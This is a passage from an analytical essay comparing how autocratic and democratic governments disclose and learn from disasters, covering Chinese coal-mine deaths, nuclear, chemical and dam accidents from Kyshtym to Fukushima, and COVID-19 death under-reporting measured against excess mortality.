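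Local officials can also collude with mine owners to evade safety rules. Owners save money by spending less on ventilation and officials gain from higher coal output, so both benefit from lenient inspections, while miners bear the risk. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, tested whether such collusion becomes more common when the central government hands control of mines to lower levels. China both decentralised and recentralised its coal industry, so they could study changes in each direction. Decentralisation was associated with higher death rates, which is what they expected to see if local control makes collusion easier.

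The true increase may have been larger than the recorded one, because officials who collude with mine owners over ventilation can also help them conceal deaths. Critics of China's mining statistics say that small mines hide accidents, that the figures often omit subcontracted workers, and that some accidents are recorded as natural disasters.

Competition between officials also affects accident deaths. Shi and Xi (2018) found that coal-mine deaths in a Chinese city tended to rise and fall with those in other cities in the same province. The pattern stopped at provincial borders, so a more likely explanation than shared geology is that provinces rank their city leaders against one another. A leader judged this way needs only to look no worse than his rivals, which can push every city to become safer but can also let them all become lax.

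These studies show that an autocracy can give officials strong reasons to prevent deaths without holding competitive elections. But it lacks an independent way to check the results. In a country with a free press and independent courts, a widow or a journalist can contradict the official death toll. China's central government had to rely mainly on figures from officials whose careers depended on those figures, and its newspapers were only a partial check. Papers run by the Communist Party covered accidents in state-owned mines less than those in private ones, while more independent papers showed no such difference.

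Targets can also shift danger to something that nobody is measuring. In 2014, China revised its environmental law, raised the penalties for pollution and began evaluating local officials partly on pollution control. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Dying to Survive* that this led to about 60% more industrial accidents in heavily polluting industries. They counted accidents in news reports from 2008 to 2017 instead of relying on official figures. Polluting and cleaner industries had similar numbers of accidents before 2014, but polluting industries had more afterwards. Listed companies in polluting industries also cut their safety spending compared with other companies, which suggests that they funded cleaner production partly at the expense of workers' safety.

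Censors may have kept some accidents out of the news. This would distort the estimate only if they treated polluting industries differently from others, which they may have done because the government was paying special attention to those industries. Chen and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at accidents with no more than three deaths, and when they added official data. They also say that the Chinese government stopped publishing information on industrial accidents in 2018, after a series of major accidents, which makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether the country's factories and mines have become safer since then.

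## Disclosure and learning after major nuclear, chemical and dam accidents

Provincial officials in China could adjust a year's accident total, and outsiders had few ways to detect it. A single famous accident is easier to check, because archives eventually open and investigators can interview survivors. Historians can compare what the government knew with what it told people. The table lists eight such accidents, four in autocracies and four in democracies. For each, it gives one disclosure lag for the accident and another for its cause, because a government can announce an accident at once and still hide its cause for decades.

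| Accident | Date | Estimated deaths | Lag until the public knew of it | Lag until a full official account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union (nuclear waste) | 29 September 1957 | No reliable count | 19 years | 32 years |
| Banqiao, China (dam) | 8 August 1975 | 26,000 to 230,000 | Toll secret for decades | 30 years for the toll |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union (anthrax) | 2 April 1979 | At least 66 | Months, with a false cause | 13 years until the state admitted the cause |
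| Chernobyl, Soviet Union (reactor) | 26 April 1986 | About 30 within months, and hundreds to tens of thousands later | Under 3 days | 5 years |
| Windscale, Britain (reactor) | 10 October 1957 | About 100 to 240, from cancer | 1 to 2 days | 30 years |
| Three Mile Island, United States (reactor) | 28 March 1979 | None identified | Hours | 7 months |
| Bhopal, India (chemical plant) | 2–3 December 1984 | About 3,800 to more than 15,000 | Hours | 1 year, still disputed |
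| Fukushima, Japan (reactors) | 11 March 2011 | One from radiation, over 2,300 linked to the evacuation | Hours | 16 months |

The death estimates are rough and don't all measure the same thing. The lower figure for Banqiao covers people who drowned, and the higher one adds deaths from disease and hunger afterwards. Cancer deaths from radiation are estimated with models because doctors can't tell which cancers an accident caused. The range of later deaths from Chernobyl comes from the Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), which also blames "authoritarian crisis bungling" for making the accident worse.

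### Two plutonium plants in 1957

Kyshtym and Windscale make the closest comparison, because both plants produced plutonium for nuclear weapons and the accidents happened 11 days apart.

At the Mayak complex near Kyshtym, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded after its cooling failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people away without telling them why, and took eight months or more to evacuate some villages. The outside world first heard of the explosion in 1976, when the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in a magazine article. The Soviet government confirmed it in 1989. The US Central Intelligence Agency had known about it for years but had not disclosed it either.

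Workers at Windscale, in north-west England, found the fuel in a reactor on fire. The authorities soon stopped the sale of milk from farms across about 500 square kilometres, because radioactive iodine from the fire collects in milk and then in the thyroid glands of children who drink it. They could not have done this without admitting there had been an accident.

The British government was much less open about the cause. William Penney, who led the inquiry, was himself a senior official of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a summary of Penney's report because he feared the details would make the United States less willing to share nuclear weapons technology. The full report came out in 1988, only a year before the Soviet Union admitted to Kyshtym.

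Britain closed both Windscale reactors, and in 1959 Parliament created a licensing system for nuclear sites. But the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites, including Windscale. Secrecy there seems to have persisted long after the 1957 fire. In the 1990s, The Independent reported an insider's claim that even the company's own management was often not told about safety problems at the site, by then called Sellafield.

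### The warning from Leningrad

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water boils in tubes running through a large block of graphite. Operators control the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep it going. The design had two dangerous features.

Water absorbs far more neutrons than steam, so in some conditions boiling sped up the reaction, which caused more boiling. The control rods could also speed up the reaction. Each had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing section, and when an operator pulled the rod fully out, about 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite. As the rod went back in, the graphite displaced this water and, because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up. If nearly all the rods were out, an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the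 power.

Engineers had a warning about the RBMK reactor more than ten years before Chernobyl. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs an earlier accident, mostly from the memoirs of people who worked at the plant. On the night of 30 November 1975, an operator disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor is hard to restart just after a shutdown because it builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Under pressure to meet its electricity target, the shift broke the rules by pulling out almost every control rod. Only one part of the core came back to power. It overheated, a fuel channel burst, and the plant released radioactive material over the surrounding area without warning anyone.

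The ministry that ran the nuclear weapons programme also owned the Leningrad plant, and it investigated the accident itself. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. Chernobyl belonged to a different ministry, whose staff were not allowed to read the findings. On 1 December, the day after the accident, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad asked to see the shift log, but the plant's director had forbidden his staff to share it. The same day, the Soviet government approved the design of two more RBMK reactors at Chernobyl, one of which later exploded.

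The ministry did learn something. Yusov and colleagues report that it added control rods and automatic controls, and required at least 15 rods' worth of absorption to remain in the core. But it did not explain the rule properly. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, is the most authoritative account of Chernobyl, written by an expert group for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The group found that the operators thought the minimum was there to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

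Secrecy doesn't explain everything, however. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded revealed the problem with the rods. Early in 1984, the chief designers wrote to all the RBMK plants that they intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. They never imposed the limit, and the IAEA's experts concluded that the matter had apparently been forgotten. Many people in the industry seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

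### The explosion and the three days after it

On 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's staff were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat, but its power fell almost to zero, and they could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, partly because xenon had built up. To reach that level, they withdrew most of the control rods. According to later calculations, the remaining margin was equivalent to about eight rods, roughly half the minimum.

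At 1.23 a.m. somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that investigators could not establish. The control rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully. According to calculations cited by a Soviet commission, power rose by a factor of several tens within about five seconds, and the reactor was destroyed. The IAEA's experts thought the rods had probably been decisive, but said nobody could be certain what started the surge.

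About 49,000 people lived in Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers. On the Saturday after the explosion, children went to school and families spent time outdoors. Nobody alerted or evacuated the town, a mile from the plant, while the fires were still burning, according to a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Buses began evacuating people at about 2 p.m. on Sunday, some 36 hours after the explosion.

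On Monday morning, when the Soviet government had still told the public nothing, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Swedish engineers first looked for a leak at their own plant, then used the wind direction to trace the source to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government issued a short statement at about 9 that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

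News of the Kyshtym accident took 19 years to get out, much longer than news of Chernobyl, although the same political system was in charge both times. Kyshtym's fallout came down inside the Soviet Union, while Chernobyl's crossed several borders and was detected by instruments in other countries. How long disclosure takes therefore depends on how easily outsiders can detect an accident as well as on how much the government wants to hide it.

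The delay harmed people's health. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, many after drinking contaminated milk, though few have died of it. Iodine tablets and an early, well-publicised ban on local milk, like the one around Windscale, would have prevented some of these cancers.

### How the official cause changed

The Soviet Union soon became more open about the accident itself. The IAEA records that Moscow offered to share information on 9 May, and Soviet scientists presented a detailed account to foreign experts in Vienna that August. They attributed the accident mainly to an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisory group found this explanation plausible and largely accepted it.

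Soviet experts had already offered a different explanation in private. A researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear research centre, blamed the reactor's design in a letter to the country's leaders on 9 May. By the end of the month, a group of experts at the power ministry had also blamed the faulty rods. At two meetings in June, the council that oversaw nuclear science blamed the staff. Although the authorities told the world that the operators were at fault, they announced design changes to the other RBMK reactors within about six weeks of the explosion. These included adding extra absorbers to the core and raising the minimum absorption from 15 rods' worth to 30.

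Western nuclear professionals, anxious to reassure the public about their own plants, endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International. In 1987 a Soviet court sent several of Chernobyl's managers and engineers to prison.

The official account began to change in 1990, when the Soviet nuclear regulator appointed a commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg. It reported in 1991 that the reactor had broken the Soviet Union's own safety rules when it was designed, and that the responsible authorities had approved it anyway. INSAG-7 followed in 1992 and withdrew several accusations against the operators:

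- No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 megawatts, though the experts thought there should have been one.
- The chief engineer had the authority to approve switching off the emergency cooling system, and had done so. The experts thought it had no effect on the accident.
- The rules required staff to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. In 1986 the experts had said that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but they now thought it might have destroyed it sooner.

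INSAG-7 still partly blamed the operators, who had let the rod margin fall too low and had changed the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in an unexpected state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, attacked the report in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995). He had gone to prison for his part in the accident, so he had a personal interest in blaming the design, but he also knew the plant far better than most of his critics.

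It is hard to credit the Soviet system with correcting itself, because Shteynberg's commission worked in a much freer country than the one that had blamed the operators. By 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and held partly competitive elections, and the country broke up at the end of 1991.

### Anthrax and a dam

The Sverdlovsk case shows how long a false explanation can last when the evidence stays inside the country. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records, but local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

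The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the story about meat plausible. In 1992, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson and his colleagues visited the city that year and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. After the accident, the Soviet Union continued its illegal weapons programme and moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

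The Banqiao dam in Henan, China, failed after a typhoon brought more rain than its builders had allowed for. Dozens of smaller dams also failed. The hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended more sluice gates than officials were willing to build. People in neighbouring areas would almost certainly have known about a flood of this size, but the state kept the death toll secret until 2005. Soon after the disaster, it ordered safety checks of reservoirs across the country. As with the RBMK, officials improved other sites without letting the public judge who had been at fault.

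### Ignored warnings and unpunished failures in democracies

The American counterpart to the Leningrad accident occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency water supply. The reactor was at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but his memos stalled in its bureaucracy. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, made the same mistake with the same type of reactor, and about half the core melted.

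State secrecy played no part in this failure, and the response differed from the one after Chernobyl. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission that was led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president, and included a local resident. The commission published its findings within seven months, including what had happened with the Davis-Besse memos. The regulator changed its rules on training and control rooms, and the industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants. In his foreword to INSAG-7, the IAEA's director general said that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, although those lessons were public.

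Japan also had outside experts and a free press before Fukushima, but its regulator was weak. The agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials often took jobs in the industry when they retired. (Similarly, the Soviet regulator was until 1984 a division of the ministry responsible for the RBMK's design.) In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. TEPCO did not tell the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height struck.

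The Japanese government ordered the first evacuations on the evening of the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it held back computer forecasts of where the fallout would go, and some families fled into its path. TEPCO, the plant's operator, took two months to say publicly that the fuel had melted. In 2016 it admitted that its president at the time of the accident had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". In 2012, an independent commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and found that the industry had captured its regulator. Roullier and Larouzée (2025), in *How Do Countries with Identical Hazards End Up with Different Industrial Safety*, note that Japan created an independent regulator the same year.

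Bhopal is the hardest case for the view that democracy protects people. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, and about 40 tonnes escaped as gas over the poor districts nearby. Several safety systems were out of service. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, blamed sabotage, while Indian investigators blamed the plant's design and management. The press was free to publish warnings, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been writing since 1982 that the factory could kill the city's people, but the government did not respond.

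Voters also did not punish the Congress party, which governed both India and Madhya Pradesh, the state where Bhopal is. It won a national landslide within weeks of the disaster and kept control of the state the following year. The assassination of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that October probably mattered more to most voters than the disaster. The victims were also a tiny share of the electorate, and under Plümper and Neumayer's theory, a democracy may neglect such a group.

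The Indian government gave itself the sole right to sue on the victims' behalf, and in 1989 it settled with Union Carbide for $470 million. That was less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people counted as injured. A court convicted seven former managers in 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, and sentenced them to two years in prison. India did strengthen its environmental and factory laws, and in 1986 the United States began requiring companies to tell communities about the dangerous chemicals they stored.

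### What eight cases can support

All four democracies told the public about the accident within two days. Among the autocracies, only the Soviet Union after Chernobyl came close, and it announced the accident only after Sweden had detected the fallout. If speed were unrelated to regime type, there would be a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) that all four democracies would be among the five fastest countries. This is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that the eight cases were picked at random.

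The evidence on independent inquiries is weaker. Only the United States and Japan appointed one soon after the accident. Britain let the operator investigate itself, and India's state government ended a judicial inquiry into Bhopal before it was finished. If regime type made no difference, there would still be about a 21% chance that both independent inquiries took place in democracies.

Military secrecy explains part of the contrast. Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Windscale were all military sites. Britain took 30 years to publish its full findings on Windscale, while Moscow took 13 years to admit the Sverdlovsk accident and 32 to admit Kyshtym. Britain was much quicker only in admitting that an accident had happened, but that was the information people needed to protect themselves.

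These cases are very weak evidence of how often accidents begin, because a list with four accidents from each kind of regime would look the same if one kind had ten times as many accidents. Warnings came before accidents under both kinds of regime, at Banqiao, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Fukushima. Roullier and Larouzée argue that authoritarian governments tend to regulate only after a disaster, but several of their examples of regulation that followed a disaster come from democracies, including Italy, France and Japan.

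The choice of cases could exaggerate the difference in openness. Three of the four autocratic accidents happened in the Soviet Union, which was unusually secretive, and Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk are famous partly because the authorities covered them up. Replacing Kyshtym with the 2015 explosions in the Chinese port of Tianjin, which residents filmed and posted online within minutes, would make disclosure in autocracies look faster.

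But a list of known accidents also leaves out those that a government has hidden. Suppose an autocracy has had ten serious accidents. One became public within days, four came to light after 20 years, and five are still secret. The average delay in disclosure for the five known accidents is 16 years, but the true average is longer and still growing because of the five secret ones. Most of what we know about Soviet accidents came out as the Soviet Union opened up and collapsed, and the Chinese government has not gone through anything similar.

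## COVID-19 as a test of a new and fast-moving hazard

The Soviet Union could hide the Kyshtym explosion for 19 years because the fallout stayed inside its borders. No government can hide a pandemic for that long, because the disease keeps spreading until everyone notices it. But hiding one for even a few weeks can cause many deaths.

A pandemic also resembles a new and fast-moving hazard much more than a famine does. Sen's argument relies on famine being slow, familiar and cheap to stop. In January 2020, nobody knew how easily the new coronavirus spread, how many infected people would die, or whether masks and school closures would help. The strongest measure was to keep whole populations at home, which costs far more than famine relief that pays the poorest tenth to build roads.

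A government has little time to act against a fast-spreading virus. Suppose infections double every four days, and one infected person in 100 dies, about 20 days after catching the virus. If a city records its tenth death today, about 1,000 people had caught the virus by 20 days ago. Infections have doubled five times since then, to about 32,000, so about 320 people will die even if the virus stops spreading today. If it stops four days from now, about 640 will die. A journalist who finds hungry labourers can warn a government before many people die, but by the time one can report the first deaths in an epidemic, the virus has been spreading for weeks.

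### Wuhan before the lockdown

The earliest known patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and an eye doctor, Li Wenliang, warned former classmates in a private chat. The next day the commission publicly reported 27 cases and said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people.

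The disclosure lag for the outbreak was short, but local officials then hid how serious it was. On 1 January, Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they made Li Wenliang sign a reprimand. The city then reported no new cases for nearly two weeks, during which its legislature and then the province's held their annual meetings. Nie and colleagues found fewer recorded coal-mine accidents in the season of these meetings. On 18 January, a neighbourhood in the city held a banquet for tens of thousands of families.

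Beijing also kept information from the public. The national health authorities sent experts to Wuhan on 31 December, and on 3 January they told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. A team in Shanghai released the virus's genetic sequence to the world without authorisation on 11 January, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day. On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, a related disease that spread from China in 2003. The public heard no similar warning until 20 January, when the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan said on state television that the virus was spreading between people.

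Three days later, on 23 January, the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The mayor estimated that about five million people had already left, many of them for the Lunar New Year. He later said he had needed authorisation to disclose what he knew. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, 2025) also cites reports that local officials hesitated to alert Beijing without explicit approval. In February, Beijing dismissed the top party officials of Wuhan and its province, much as it had blamed local leaders for the Great Leap famine. Local officials did conceal information, but Beijing was responsible for the six days of silence after the teleconference.

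The lockdown worked once it began. Li reports that deaths in three Wuhan districts were 56% higher than predicted in the first three months of 2020, but that deaths in the rest of China did not rise overall.

### The United States and Britain

By late January, every government knew what Wuhan had concealed. The United States announced its first case on 21 January, but the government's test kits were faulty, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. On 7 February, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, and then spent weeks telling the public it would go away. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, 58 days after the first announced case.

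Britain locked down on 23 March, 52 days after confirming its first cases on 31 January. Wuhan locked down 23 days after its first public notice of the outbreak. In November 2025, Britain's public inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

The press was free in both countries and covered Wuhan's lockdown heavily, which shows that a democracy can act late even with all the information Sen considers necessary. Leaders were reluctant to impose enormous burdens to prevent deaths that voters could not yet see, and governments neglect levees for the same reason.

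Some democracies acted quickly, though. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, and South Korea was testing on a large scale by February. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, and South Korea had faced an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2015. Keefer and his co-authors found that past exposure mattered for earthquakes too.

### Official deaths and the claim of an autocratic advantage

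Official statistics soon suggested that democracies had done worse than autocracies. Narita and Sudo (2021) make the strongest version of this claim in *Curse of Democracy*, where they argue that democracy caused more deaths and larger economic losses in 2020. In the paper's September 2021 version, they extended the economic claim back to 2001 and attributed democracies' slower growth to less investment and trade.

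They used five instrumental-variable strategies instead of a simple correlation because democracies also tend to be richer and have older populations. These strategies work like Yamamura's method for corruption and depend on the same kind of assumption, here that the outside factors used to predict democracy affect deaths only through democracy.

Even a perfect version of the method would not fix unreliable official death counts. If autocracy leads governments to hide deaths, the method will correctly show that democracy raises the number of *reported* deaths, but it will not measure how many people died.

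Contrary to the usual story about decisive dictators, Narita and Sudo identify weaker and narrower containment at the start of the outbreak as a key cause of the difference, rather than how quickly governments introduced policies. Kaim and Kubbe's *Who Is the Master of Disasters?* (2025), which compares 150 countries, credits autocracies with swift mobilisation but concludes that democracies recover better and that poor transparency weakens autocracies over time.

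### Subtracting official deaths from excess deaths

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, tested the official figures against excess mortality. Suppose a country normally has 40,000 deaths a month. In one month of the pandemic it has 46,000, and the government attributes 2,000 of them to COVID-19. Excess mortality is 6,000, so the official COVID-19 count leaves 4,000 deaths unexplained.

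A gap between excess mortality and reported COVID-19 deaths doesn't prove that anyone lied. Some governments counted only people who had tested positive, or who died in hospital, so countries with few tests missed many deaths. Excess mortality also includes people who died of other things because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go to one. But lockdowns almost eliminated flu for two winters, which lowered excess mortality and could hide COVID-19 deaths. An estimate of excess mortality also depends on which earlier years serve as the baseline, and many poor countries don't register deaths well enough to produce one.

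So they used data from March 2020 to December 2021 to estimate how the gap varied with democracy among countries with similar incomes, age structures, vaccination rates, reported infections, containment policies and government effectiveness. They did this for 93 countries that had recorded their total deaths, and again for 158 countries, adding those whose total the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated with a model.

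The table compares deaths per 100,000 people per month in the most democratic and the most autocratic countries. Neumayer and Plümper calculate the 12.7 figure themselves, and the other figures come from applying their coefficients to the same difference in democracy scores.

| Measure | 93 countries | 158 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | 3.8 higher in democracies | 3.0 higher |
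| Excess deaths | 9.0 lower | 4.4 lower |
| Gap between the two | 12.7 lower | 7.4 lower |

The result for the gap is statistically strong in both groups, but the result for excess deaths is borderline significant in the smaller group and not significant in the larger one. In a country of 50 million, a gap of 12.7 would mean about 6,350 extra uncounted deaths a month.

Neumayer and Plümper are confident that the autocratic advantage does not exist. Their evidence that autocracies hid deaths is good, but their evidence that democracies prevented more deaths is weaker, because they compared countries with similar numbers of reported infections. Suppose two countries have the same population. In country A, a million people catch the virus and 10,000 die, while in country B, 100,000 catch it and 1,200 die. B saved thousands of lives by preventing infections, but A would look better in a model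 that holds infections constant, because a smaller share of its patients died. Autocracies that under-reported infections would also appear to have too many deaths for the number infected.

Other features of the data probably make the gap look too small. When the WHO modelled a country's total deaths, it used the official COVID-19 count as a predictor, so a government that hid deaths also lowered its estimated excess deaths. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths. The result also depends on how democracy is measured. With Polity scores, it was only borderline significant in the smaller group and disappeared in the larger one.

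### Other signs of falsified data

A later test covered up to 197 states and used the ratio of excess to reported deaths instead of the difference. Each extra 0.1 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy was associated with a ratio about 5.8% lower, which compounds to about 38% lower for a gap of 0.8. If an autocracy had four excess deaths for every COVID-19 death it reported, a similar country scoring 0.8 higher would have about 2.5.

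The same test included checks for invented numbers. In many kinds of data that grow quickly, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, a pattern known as Benford's law. Real daily counts also jump around, so a series that is too smooth is suspicious. Figures from autocracies departed further from both patterns. But most countries reported too few deaths for the digit test to work well. Belarus's figures are suspicious even without a test, because it never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021.

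Differences in health systems and populations explained much more of the variation in undercounting than democracy did. Democracy accounted for about 12% of the variation the model could explain, compared with 31% for health system capacity.

Under-reporting was also not confined to autocracies. Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, estimated that 45–55% of 134 governments misreported deaths in 2020 and 2021. Together these countries reported 5.08 million COVID-19 deaths, but the actual number was about 12.47 million. Misreporting was worse where institutions and society placed fewer constraints on the government, but also in countries that held elections then. An election gives a leader a reason to hide deaths, and only independent courts, statisticians and journalists make hiding them hard. Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated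 Covid Deaths by the Millions* notes that Karlinsky and Shayo did not claim to have shown causation, and that some officials may simply have been reluctant to record COVID-19 without certain proof.

False figures can make an epidemic worse, because people who think the danger is small take fewer precautions. *Information Manipulation and Repression*, a study of 83 Russian regions, found that misinformation about deaths reduced compliance with restrictions. Even within this one authoritarian country, manipulation varied with the strength of local civil society and the opposition's share of seats in regional parliaments.

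Many countries rank differently when official deaths are replaced with excess deaths. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps Between Official and Excess COVID-19 Mortality Measures*, sorted countries into four equal groups by each measure and found that three-fifths of the countries fell into a different group when the measure changed. *Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025), published in *Social Science Quarterly*, used excess deaths and found lower mortality in countries with more liberal democracy and stronger institutions. Among democracies, it linked lower mortality to "centripetal" systems, which bring many groups into government but concentrate authority at the centre.

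That study also allowed for the effect of neighbouring countries on one another. A rise in one country's excess mortality was associated with higher mortality in its neighbours, and in their neighbours in turn. Ordinary regressions treat countries as independent, but in a pandemic one government's failure can cause deaths in other countries.

### China's path

China's record before December 2022 is the best evidence for an autocratic advantage. Its zero-COVID policy of mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns kept the virus from spreading through the population for almost three years. China reported 4,820 COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. One estimate that Li cites puts excess deaths at about 17,900, nearly four times as many but still very few for a country of 1.4 billion.

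China's zero-COVID policy became harder to sustain after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, because it spreads much faster than earlier variants. The government eased the rules slightly on 11 November 2022. Protests against lockdowns broke out in several cities later that month, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining controls. According to *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of the population then caught the virus in one wave. At one point that December, infections were doubling roughly every 1.6 days, a rate that would multiply them more than 400 times in two weeks.

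China officially counted about 81,000 hospital deaths between 9 December and 30 January. Researchers had no access to national death records, so they estimated the true toll from indirect evidence. The first four estimates below come from the review by Fung and colleagues. The fifth is from *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The last is from a study described in *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China’s Zero-COVID Exit*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

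| Evidence | Estimated deaths | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Online searches for mourning and funerals | 0.71 million | All ages |
| Obituaries | 0.92 million (0.43 to 1.45 million) | City residents |
| Survey asking about deaths in the family | 1.35 million | All ages |
| University obituaries and online searches | 1.87 million (0.71 to 4.43 million) | Aged 30 and over |
| Model of how the virus spread | 1.41 million (1.14 to 1.73 million) | All ages, COVID-19 deaths only |
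| Death notices of prominent people | 1.44 to 2.56 million | Over 65 |

Fung and colleagues partly attribute the wide range of estimates to how many deaths each team expected in a normal winter. The lowest estimate assumes about 24,400 a day and the highest about 21,000, but this difference adds up to only about 0.2 million deaths over the two worst months. Most of the disagreement is about how many people actually died. Fung and colleagues rated all the national estimates at high risk of bias. The most reliable studies used official death records, but covered only one town and one district in Shanghai, where deaths were 154% and 174% above the expected number.

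The death notices are useful because the state announces the deaths of prominent people even when it hides others. The researchers tracked 10,705 senior officials, legislators and academicians over 65, and found that weekly deaths rose to more than ten times the usual level at the end of December. They treat 1.44 million deaths as a minimum, assuming that ordinary people of the same age and sex were at least as likely to die. That assumption may be too strong, because good medical care had kept some of the elite alive with serious illnesses that would already have killed other people. Still, the finding shows that the people closest to power had little protection, so the Communist Party's leaders had a personal reason to manage the exit well, in addition to any concern for the public.

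They had also had time to prepare. In May 2022, researchers published a model that projected about 1.55 million deaths over six months if the virus spread without controls. China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but with domestic vaccines that proved less effective against Omicron, and it did not approve foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. When the controls ended, protection from boosters had waned, and hospitals were short of antiviral drugs and intensive-care beds. Pharmacies ran out of basic fever medicine within days.

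The government had censored much of the discussion that might have led to a better exit. In May 2022, after the head of the WHO said zero-COVID was not sustainable, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. Xi Jinping had made the policy a symbol of his leadership, so an official who proposed a planned exit risked seeming disloyal. With no opposition party to promise a different policy, the government kept zero-COVID until the virus was already escaping control, then abandoned it almost overnight.

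Even so, China probably lost fewer people than most large countries. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal in the 35 months of zero-COVID, and that the policy saved about 767,000 lives after subtracting deaths in the winter wave. These figures are inferred from online search data and are imprecise. But even the highest estimate of deaths that winter, 2.56 million, is about 1,800 per million people, while the United States had officially recorded more than 3,000 per million by the end of 2022. SCCEI puts India's cumulative toll 42–162% above China's.

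China saved many lives by responding quickly at first, but it was slow to correct its policy and lost part of that gain. Neumayer and Plümper's data end a year before China abandoned zero-COVID, so they include its success but omit most of its deaths.

Some democracies also kept the virus out, and they handled the end of their controls better than China did. Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan all had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021, helped by being islands. New Zealand's government announced in October 2021 that it would gradually give up trying to eliminate the virus. It let the virus spread the following year, after vaccinating most adults with an mRNA vaccine. China dropped its controls 14 months after New Zealand's announcement, at the start of winter.

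## What averages can and cannot say about the worst cases

Most of China's COVID-19 deaths came in a single winter. Disasters are often heavy-tailed in this way, meaning that a few extreme events cause most of the harm. A country's average record is therefore a poor guide to its worst case.

### Two nuclear accidents and 173 others

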